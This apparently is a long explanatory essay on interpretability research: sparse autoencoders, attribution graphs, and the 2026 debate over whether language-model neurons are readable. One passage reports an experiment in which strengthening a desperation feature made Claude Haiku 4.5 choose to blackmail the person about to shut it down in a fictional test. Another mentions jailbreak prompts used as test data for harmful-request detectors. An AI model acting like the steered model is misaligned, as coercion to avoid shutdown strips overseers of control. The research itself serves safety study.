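The autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a list of strengths, one for each dictionary entry:

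*f*ᵢ = ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ),

where *w*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the weights and bias for entry *i*. Most of the strengths should be zero, which is why the list is called a sparse code. The decoder multiplies each strength by the entry's direction *d*ᵢ and adds up the results, plus a constant vector *c*, to reconstruct the original:

*x̂* = *c* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained both parts to minimise the average of

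‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁‖*d*₁‖ + *f*₂‖*d*₂‖ + … + *f*ₙ‖*d*ₙ‖).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the total strength of the active entries, weighted by λ, which researchers choose. A larger λ gives a shorter code and a worse reconstruction. The penalty includes the length of each direction, ‖*d*ᵢ‖, because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

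The network that stores five features in two numbers shows why the penalty is necessary. Suppose the dictionary contains the five directions of the pentagon, and the activations are (1, 0) because only feature 1 is present. The dictionary can reconstruct this vector from feature 1 with strength 1, or from features 2 and 5 with strength 1.62 each, since their second components cancel. Both reconstructions are perfect, but if λ is 0.2, the first has a penalty of 0.20 and the second a penalty of 0.65, so training favours the first, correct reconstruction.

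The penalty also makes the trained autoencoder underestimate the strength of features, a problem known as shrinkage. If the strength of feature 1 drops to 0.9, the reconstruction error rises to 0.01 but the penalty falls to 0.18, so the total is 0.19 instead of 0.20. Some newer designs avoid shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest entries, such as 32.

Researchers usually call the entries "features". That can be misleading, because an entry may not match anything the network itself uses.

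### From 512 neurons to Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had 512 to 131,072 entries, and many entries were much easier to describe than the neurons. One responded to Arabic script, for example, and another to base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary letters and digits.

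Bricken and colleagues tested how much the dictionary captured by replacing the neurons' activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network predicted text. With 4,096 entries, the network kept 79% of the benefit it normally gets from its neurons. One of the largest dictionaries raised this to 94.5%. They warn against reading too much into these percentages, because they expect a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more entries than the last.

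Eight months later, the same group at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream at the middle layer.

| Entries in the dictionary | Share never active in a sample of 10 million tokens | Entries in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The "over 30 million features" in Amodei's essay therefore include about 22 million entries that were never active in the sample. In each of the three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 entries were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

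The entries in use included some that researchers might never have thought to train a probe for. One was active on a misspelled variable name in Python, similar mistakes in two other programming languages, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions. It was not active on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers forced the entry to a high value on correct code, the model predicted an error message, and when they forced it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the correct version's output.

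Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet can name them all. Whether a concept had an entry depended heavily on how often it appeared in the text. A dictionary with N working entries had about an even chance of including a concept that occurred once in N tokens. A dictionary would therefore need about a billion working entries to have the same chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. For a single layer of Qwen3-32B, such a dictionary would need 10 trillion weights, roughly 300 times as many as the model has.

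"Scaling Monosemanticity" reported that its dictionaries were quite likely orders of magnitude short of all the features, even at the one layer it studied. Covering every layer with the methods of the time would have taken much more compute than training Claude 3 Sonnet itself. But a missing entry doesn't always mean missing information. Entries for "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City, even if the city has no entry of its own.

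### Entries that split and entries with holes

Enlarging a dictionary also changes what its existing entries mean, so the problem is more than the expense of building a larger one. A single entry can split into several, which is known as feature splitting. In the one-layer network, the dictionary with 512 entries had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and the next size up had many more. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" entry became two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

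Some of the splits were informative. Of the three base64 entries, one responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third puzzled Bricken and colleagues until they decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. The network was treating encoded text differently from other encoded data, which nobody had suspected.

In other cases, splitting hides what researchers want to know. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", but found no dictionary entry that was active on all twelve. Each entry covered only some of the contexts, and entries became narrower as the dictionary grew.

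Absorption is more troublesome because it makes an entry's label wrong. Suppose a network has one direction for "US city" and another, at right angles to it, for "New York". Both are present with strength 1 when a text mentions New York. A dictionary with one entry for each direction has a penalty of 2λ on that text. If the New York entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same vector alone with a strength of 1.41, which reduces the penalty to 1.41λ. Training therefore tends to produce a New York entry that includes "US city", and a "US city" entry that does not activate on New York. Someone who used the "US city" entry to find every text in which the network represents a US city would miss the texts that mention New York.

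Dictionaries trained on the same network can therefore list different features. The two larger dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had a group of earthquake entries that the smallest had no equivalent for. Bricken and colleagues found that entries both split and merge from one size to the next, so a smaller dictionary is not simply a summary of a larger one. They suggest that an ideal set of features may exist, which a dictionary of unlimited size would recover. Nobody has such a set for a real language model, so dictionaries cannot be checked against it.

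Researchers can make the comparison using simulated activations built from known features. In a test described in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance, slightly more than the minimum figure for Claude 3 Sonnet. Real features may be easier to recover than simulated ones, but the result shows that a good reconstruction doesn't prove the entries are right.

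### Dictionaries for networks with random weights

Another test is to build a dictionary for a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues did this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer network. Many of the entries responded to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop, and the researchers could make little sense of the others. The trained network's dictionary was clearly better.

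Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that the usual scores no longer show this difference in larger networks. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They compared each trained model with versions whose weights were random, including one that kept the trained token vectors. As a control, they ran the trained model with each token's vector replaced by new random noise every time the token appeared.

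They trained sparse autoencoders on all of these and picked 100 entries at random from each. A language model described each entry from texts that activated it, then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples were the ones that activated the entry. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

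The descriptions for the random networks were often accurate, because random layers still carry information about which words a text contains, as the probes on BERT showed. But such descriptions are about the text and reveal nothing that the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activated each entry. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of abstract concepts.

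Heap and colleagues accept that some entries clearly reflect what a network has learned, and they cite work on chess in which autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They object to the average score. A scan that accurately labelled 90% of a network's entries would be impressive only if a random copy of the network scored much lower.

### A practical test at Google DeepMind

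Google DeepMind, which had trained the hundreds of autoencoders in Gemma Scope, lowered the priority of this research in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on its interpretability team had reasoned that even without a list of true features, a good dictionary should help with some task people care about. They chose detecting harmful requests to a Gemma model with 9 billion weights.

The researchers trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get past a model's safeguards, and the test set used different jailbreaks from the training set. The researchers also made some harmful prompts harmless by adding an instruction, for example to count the words in the text. They expected a detector based on a few dictionary entries to work better on new prompts, because it would be less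 able to learn accidental patterns.

Ordinary linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones. The autoencoders had not been trained on real conversations, so the researchers trained them further on chat data, but this closed only about half the gap.

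They also trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, and on new prompts it did significantly worse than a probe trained on the originals. The probe could use everything in the reconstruction, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded information about harmful intent. This conflicts with the proposal's fifth premise, that whatever a scan leaves out is harmless, because a safety check would look for that information.

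The dictionary did help in one way, by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. The researchers corrected this before running the comparison. Even this may not require a dictionary, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods were about as good at spotting accidental patterns and poor data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising early results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong alternative.

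Dictionaries may have more of an advantage when labelled examples are scarce. Templeton and colleagues found useful dictionary entries with a handful of examples, then built probe directions from the same examples. In most cases, they couldn't steer the model with the probe directions as they could with the entries.

The DeepMind results started a long argument. Sam Marks, who had worked on circuits made of dictionary entries, replied that the experiment didn't test whether a dictionary was complete. Even with a perfect dictionary, a detector restricted to a few entries might not generalise better than an ordinary probe, since the best rule for recognising harmful requests might involve many concepts. He thought a fairer test would let people use their understanding of the entries. His own group had removed gender-related entries from a classifier that relied partly on people's gender, without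 needing labelled data that isolated gender. Marks acknowledged that simply deleting gendered words from the text had since proved to work well too.

Another commenter argued that the labels favoured the probe because it learned the benchmark's definition of harm from them. If the network used a slightly different concept, a dictionary that captured that concept exactly would do worse on the benchmark while describing the network better. This is a good point, since scans are supposed to find the network's own concepts, but it doesn't explain why the reconstruction lost information that a simple probe could use.

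A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that the team had based its decision on many disappointments, including this experiment. If dictionaries were a great advance, the team member argued, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they beat simple methods. Participants agreed more by the end of the discussion than at the start. Several were happy to use dictionaries to suggest hypotheses. One thought that people who had hoped for an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation had good reason to be disappointed.

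### From a dictionary to a wiring diagram

A dictionary lists what is active at one point in a network, but the proposal also requires knowing how one feature leads to the next. The MLPs make this difficult because each neuron applies its activation function to a sum of many inputs, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are present. Ameisen and colleagues addressed this by training a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but takes the vector that enters an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so that its features can replace the neurons.

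They used a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The predicted output at layer 3, for example, is

*ŷ*₃ = *D*₁₃*a*₁ + *D*₂₃*a*₂ + *D*₃₃*a*₃,

where *a*₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and *D*₁₃ holds the directions that these features write to layer 3. When a network repeats or amplifies a signal over several layers, one cross-layer feature can represent the whole sequence, which makes the resulting diagram shorter. But each feature needs a separate direction for every layer it writes to. Anthropic used 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The same number spread evenly over the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B would require about 5 trillion weights, some 150 times as many as the model has.

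A replacement model uses the transcoder's predictions in place of every MLP. With 10 million features, the replacement for a small 18-layer model had the same most likely next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it.

Since half is not close enough, they make the copy exact for one prompt at a time. They run the original model, save its attention shares and the factors it uses to rescale its vectors, and hold these fixed. At each layer and position, they also add the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one. This local replacement model reproduces every activation of the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes clear that the match holds only for that prompt, because the corrections are different for each input.

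With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant. Suppose "Dallas" has a strength of 3 and a connection of 0.8 to "Texas", while "state" has a strength of 1 and a connection of 0.5. They contribute 2.4 and 0.5. If a correction adds 0.6, "Texas" receives 3.5 in total. An attribution graph is a diagram of all such contributions, from the words of the prompt through the active features to the predicted token. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so a path traced backward stops when it reaches one.

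A full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the explanation. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

### What the graphs have shown

Probes could not show whether a model that answers "Austin" uses "Texas" along the way or has memorised the answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the question and found both a path through "Texas" and a shortcut alongside it. They checked this in the original model, where suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

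Lindsey and colleagues also gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a "green" feature changed the final word, while the same change at other positions had no effect. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

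The examples that Lindsey and colleagues published are their successes. They report "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and say that even these examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Error nodes are one reason. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, features rather than errors supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes. But only 61% of the total influence on the answer could be traced all the way back to the words of the prompt, because gaps accumulate along a path. Gaps can also fall where an explanation is most needed. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, the model refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

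Attention caused other failures. In one example of induction, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction, but not why the model attended to it, because the method takes the attention shares as given. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because B was marked as correct, but not how the model had identified the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs.

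The graphs also show only active features, although the model's output can depend on a feature being inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model invents facts about someone, researchers have to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and they need some idea of which of the millions of inactive features to check.

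Finally, the replacement may compute the right activations in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later, but the differences grew with each further layer. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test, even though they reconstructed the activations better.

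### One prompt at a time

Each graph explains a single prediction for a single prompt. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to image generators, where each graph explains only one feature at one position and one step of the generating process. No collection of graphs could cover every possible prompt, and someone has to interpret each graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit, although researchers have begun to automate the grouping of features.

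Ameisen and colleagues hoped to avoid this by reading the connections between features directly, since some of these are the same for every prompt. They mostly found these connections hard to interpret. Features that never occur together can still have strong connections because their directions overlap. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removes many of these misleading connections, but hides cases where one feature consistently prevents another from activating. The fixed connections also leave out everything that passes through attention.

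The approach did work for adding two numbers below 100, where the researchers could run all 10,000 possible questions. One feature responds when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, and another when they end in 7 and 8. Both feed a feature for answers ending in 5. Other features estimate the answer's rough size, and the model combines this estimate with the last digit. This is close to a general account of one skill, but most skills have far more possible questions.

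### What has changed in 2026

Transcoders have improved modestly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) presents a design that fixes the total number of active features but lets the number in each layer vary. On 100 prompts, 61.7% of the influence on the answer led back to the prompt, compared with 57.7% for a design that gives every layer the same number of active features. More than a third of the influence still came from error nodes. The share of input explained at important nodes was 90.2%, compared with 89.4%. These scores come from a different model than Anthropic's, so they don't measure progress since 2025.

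Researchers have also tried to reduce the number of feature activations that need to be read. A short conversation can produce thousands to millions of them, many about punctuation or wording. The June issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes an autoencoder trained on the average of the activations in one turn of a conversation. In one example, a model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it is 95. The strongest features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the new one concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. When asked which descriptions covered a turn more completely, a language model judge preferred the new ones 77% of the time. But when asked to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with the new features, compared with 95% with the ordinary ones.

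A result in the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) is a bigger problem for a scan. When a model answers "green" to a question about the colour of grass, several features related to green are active. Two of them looked almost the same by the usual criteria, which are the texts that activate a feature most and the tokens it makes more likely. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the other left it unchanged. The second feature was about the codes that web pages use for colours, and suppressing it did change the model's answer when the question was about the code for green.

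The researchers collected ten groups of three to five such lookalikes and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to guess which feature in each group would change the model's behaviour. They scored the guesses from 0, for always ranking the right feature first, to 1, for always ranking it last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that activate each feature most, Claude scored 0.457. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446. When the researchers also showed which later features each feature connects to, the score improved to 0.355.

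The researchers found the same problem in features related to desperation. In a fictional scenario, an AI assistant learns that it is about to be shut down and has the means to blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one of several similar-looking features made the model choose blackmail when the researchers strengthened it. Its connections led to features about acting on desperation, while the others' connections led to features about discussing it. Labelling each feature from the texts that activated it most might have given them all the same label.

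## Reading a network one neuron at a time

Researchers turned to feature dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. The first attempt to describe every neuron in a language model reinforced that impression. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4, then the company's best model, describe each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and most of the descriptions were poor. Nick Cammarata, who had the idea for that project, now argues that most neurons are readable.

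### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 twice for each neuron. First, GPT-4 read passages with the neuron's activation beside each token and wrote a short description. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives the example "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Then GPT-4 saw only the description and some text, and guessed the neuron's activation at every token. A program compared the guesses with the real activations, using the correlation between them as the score:

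score = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² × Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)²).

Here *a*ᵢ is the real activation at token *i*, *s*ᵢ is the simulated one, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages. The score is 1 if the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in step with the real ones, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Suppose that in a ten-token passage, a neuron has an activation of 10 on "film" and "plum", and 0 on the other eight tokens. The description mentions only films, so GPT-4 predicts 10 for "film" and 0 for everything else. The actual activations average 2, the predictions average 1, and the score is 80/√(160 × 90) = 0.67. If the description also mentions fruit, and GPT-4 correctly predicts 10 for both words but wrongly predicts 10 for a third token, the score is 0.76.

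People often quote the project's result as 1.7%. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, this is the share of neurons (5,203) whose description explained more than half of the variance in their activations. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so the threshold is a score of about 0.7. About 1,000 neurons reached 0.8. The first description of the example neuron explains 44% of the variance, so the neuron would miss the threshold even though that description is exactly right about half of what the neuron does.

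A low score could therefore mean that the neuron was a jumble, that GPT-4 had described it badly, or that GPT-4 had made poor guesses from a good description. There is evidence that GPT-4 was part of the problem. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that people wrote better explanations than GPT-4 did, and that scores rose when a more capable model wrote the descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions were too broad, and scores also rose when it thought of possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. The network mattered too, since training models with different activation functions improved the scores, and the method worked worse on larger models.

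Huang, Geiger and colleagues, in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, treated each description as a claim that the neuron activates on every text about a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether they carry the concept to the rest of the network, and found little or no causal effect of the kind described.

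### The cat-and-car neuron again

On 15 October 2026, Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis. It returns to InceptionV1's neuron for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen the neuron's images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. He decided it was a V shape.

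The new label also fits images that were not part of the original puzzle. The neuron responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and rounded shapes lower its activation. This is better evidence for the label than if it fit only the examples it was made to explain. The cat legs are harder to explain, unless a pair of legs counts as a V.

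In such cases, Cammarata advises describing a neuron without using groups of nouns. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Cammarata reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose, whether the thing in that pose is a car, a dog or something else. A researcher who sorted the images that activate these neurons by object would call all of the neurons polysemantic.

Cammarata also rejects the other main evidence from that network, the car feature that seemed to be stored among dog neurons so that later layers could recover it. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. If so, the circuit is not an example of superposition, because overlapping features save space only if the network can separate them again. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit like it.

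InceptionV1's last layer had seemed the least readable, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with newer architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones learned coarser categories. A single neuron might cover many kinds of car, where a larger network would have a neuron for each kind. The superposition hypothesis would suggest that the smaller networks would instead combine unrelated things to save space.

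These experiments strongly challenge the standard account of InceptionV1. They are weaker evidence about language models, which have to store far more facts. Even if every neuron in a language model had a clear job, there would still be superposition in the residual stream. In Qwen3-32B, 1.64 million neurons write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions, or 320 neurons per dimension. The vectors they add must therefore overlap, and later neurons have to pick out the signals they use.

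### Neurons that branch as they grow

Cammarata's alternative explanation for neurons that seem to detect several unrelated things is "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron that detects one thing also starts to respond to something related, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron mixed unrelated things.

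The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper on image models that Cammarata co-wrote, before he had watched neurons change during training. He has since retrained the original InceptionV1 architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and followed the least readable neurons he could find. They were spreading into neighbouring territory.

If superposition is correct and a network combines features merely because they rarely occur together, many combinations would work equally well, so training again from a different random start should produce different ones. If recursive generalization is correct and each new meaning develops from an old one, similar combinations should appear again. Researchers can test this on any network they have the resources to train several times.

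The common origin of a neuron's inputs can also be hard to see. In a frontier model, Cammarata found a neuron that mostly responded to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing text encoded in base64. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture. But when he decoded the base64, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali also led back to "pr".

Cammarata lists several possible reasons why a neuron looks polysemantic. The researcher's tools or explanation may be poor, the network may have learned badly, the neuron may have branched, or, last on his list, there may be superposition. *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes him as saying that he used to think of neurons as nouns and now thinks of them as "control flow", the part of a program that determines which instructions run next. On this view, which signals a neuron lets through matters more than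 what it detects.

### The audits

The Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, examined a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, the network from the 2023 project, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. The 95% margin of error for such a sample is about four percentage points, so the share for the whole network should be between 66% and 74%, or roughly 203,000 to 227,000 neurons. This margin covers only sampling error. If the judgments were too generous, a larger sample would narrow the margin but the estimate would still be too high.

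The audit of Qwen3-32B counted neuron poles rather than neurons, because a neuron can do one job when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Each neuron in this model computes two weighted sums of its inputs. The first, called the gate, passes through SiLU, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron's activation is SiLU's output multiplied by the second sum. If the gate is 3 and the second sum is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second sum is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate is −3, either second sum gives an activation within 0.3 of zero. The neuron then multiplies its outgoing weights by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds a vector in the opposite direction from a positive one.

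Qwen3-32B has about 3.28 million poles. Cammarata's preliminary estimates would divide them as follows.

| Cammarata's judgement | Share of poles | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% | 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | About 7% | 230,000 |
| Not yet understood | About 2% to 4% | 66,000 to 131,000 |

The 90% for Qwen3-32B and the 70% for GPT-2 XL are not directly comparable, because a neuron with a different job at each pole would count as two successes in the Qwen audit and perhaps as a failure in the GPT-2 XL audit. If the poles were independent, 81% of Qwen's neurons (90% of 90%) would have one main job at each pole.

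Cammarata warns against taking the numbers too seriously, and says he kept an overall score in the essay because early reviewers felt lost without one. The result depends on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. The auditing tool also reported some unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron, often because it looked only at the text before each token and missed that the next word was "boat". Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97% in smaller samples that he examined more closely, counting only strong activations.

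Auditing every pole would require AI agents, which can read lists of passages, examine a neuron's connections and run experiments. At ten minutes per pole, one agent would take 62 years to read Qwen3-32B, and a thousand agents would take about 23 days. A company could do that, though checking the results would take more time.

### The companion paper

The essay says that models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, gave similar results, and that a companion paper will contain the details. That paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November, but it studies a much smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

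They first tested whether weak activations matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations in the selected experts and set the rest to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to judge neurons mainly by their strong activations. Different neurons are strongly active on different tokens, so a neuron set to zero on one token may still matter on another. A small rise in average loss could also hide serious damage to a rare skill.

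Tigges and colleagues then looked at what each neuron does in different circuits, tracing which earlier neurons activate it and which later ones use its output. They grouped these roles into modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, and the others had only a few. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

A scan could miss a neuron's rare modes. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare tornado mode. If a mode accounts for one in a thousand of a neuron's strong activations, and an automated reader samples twenty of them at random, it has a 98% chance of missing the mode. Tracing connections may help, because the weights that support the rare mode are present whether or not a text has activated it.

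Finally, agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a neuron would activate on a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- A simulation based on the description replaced the neuron's strong activations, and recovered 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most that any simulation could have recovered.
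- The description was good enough for a model to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Vague labels pass these tests much less easily than they pass the audits. But 95% accuracy is less impressive for a neuron that is rarely active. Suppose a neuron activates on 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both the passages that activate it and those that don't. The judge will correctly flag 95 passages and wrongly flag 495, so only 16% of the flagged passages will activate the neuron. The tests are also easier when the other passages are random. If a neuron responds to Colorado, the label "US states" would usually separate passages about Colorado from random ones, but not from passages about Utah.

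The 73% is much better than OpenAI's descriptions achieved in 2023, but more than a quarter of each neuron's recoverable effect is still missing. The missing parts could cancel out or add up when many neurons act together, and testing one neuron at a time cannot show which.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) checked whether the result about weak activations holds for other models. It tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In ordinary models, which use all their neurons for every token, the share of neurons that had to be kept was much larger than 7.8%. This share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has so many more neurons that the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. It needs roughly 290,000 of its approximately 1.3 million neurons per token, so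 readable neurons alone would not make a prediction easy to follow.

### What counts as one job

Specialists were less enthusiastic about the essay than many others in the industry. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Several interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who had worked with Cammarata on the 2023 project, considered it "fine", according to a post by Evžen Wybitul that Mowshowitz quotes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

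Nanda thinks that Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. The headline figure depends heavily on this definition. With enough imagination, people can find a theme in almost any set of images, and language models are very good at it. *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, which it explains as things that Italy produces.

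Researchers could measure the problem by mixing the strongest passages from two unrelated neurons and asking the auditors what the "neuron" does. Suppose the auditors find one main job for a fraction *f* of these fake neurons and judge real single-job neurons correctly. If they find no main job for 10% of real neurons, then 10%/(1 − *f*) of the real neurons are mixtures. That is 10% if *f* is 0, 20% if *f* is 0.5, and 50% if *f* is 0.8.

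Cammarata replies that the exact threshold matters little, for example whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing or two. He cares about why things share a neuron. If the network processes the meanings as related, he would treat them as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that networks don't combine things arbitrarily. It is less helpful for predicting what a neuron will do on a new text, because "do it yourself" is hard to predict from "iy". Tigges and colleagues give a better answer. They judge neurons on their role in circuits and test whether descriptions predict activations, so nobody has to decide what counts as one concept.

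### From 1.7% to 90%

Reports of the essay often compare the 1.7% figure from 2023 with the 90% figure from 2026. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is good but its importance has been exaggerated, points out that the two aren't directly comparable. They come from different networks and measure different things. The 2023 figure is the share of neurons for which a written description predicted at least half of the variance in activations. The 2026 figure is the share of poles that an auditor judged to have one main job.

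The 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, whose weights have not changed since 2019, so the increase must come from better tools, a more lenient standard, or both. To separate the effects of the tools and the standard, researchers could have a current model describe the same 500 neurons and score the descriptions with the 2023 formula. Tests by Tigges and colleagues suggest that the tools have improved a lot, but the tests used a different network and concentrated on strong activations, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to the standard.

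Cammarata's comparison is more modest than the headlines. He cites the 1.7% figure as an example of how unreadable neurons used to look, along with a result from *Towards Monosemanticity*. In that paper, the median neuron in a one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability because the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Nanda also objects that labels may not reveal what neurons do in combination. That objection would apply even if every label were right, so Cammarata's crossword argument, which is about finding the right labels, only partly addresses it.

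Some recent work studies what neurons contribute instead of what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both when the model is naming the author of the fourth Gospel and when it is naming John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. A list of texts that activate this neuron would look like a mixture of religion and computer security. An earlier automated description based on such texts doesn't mention "John".

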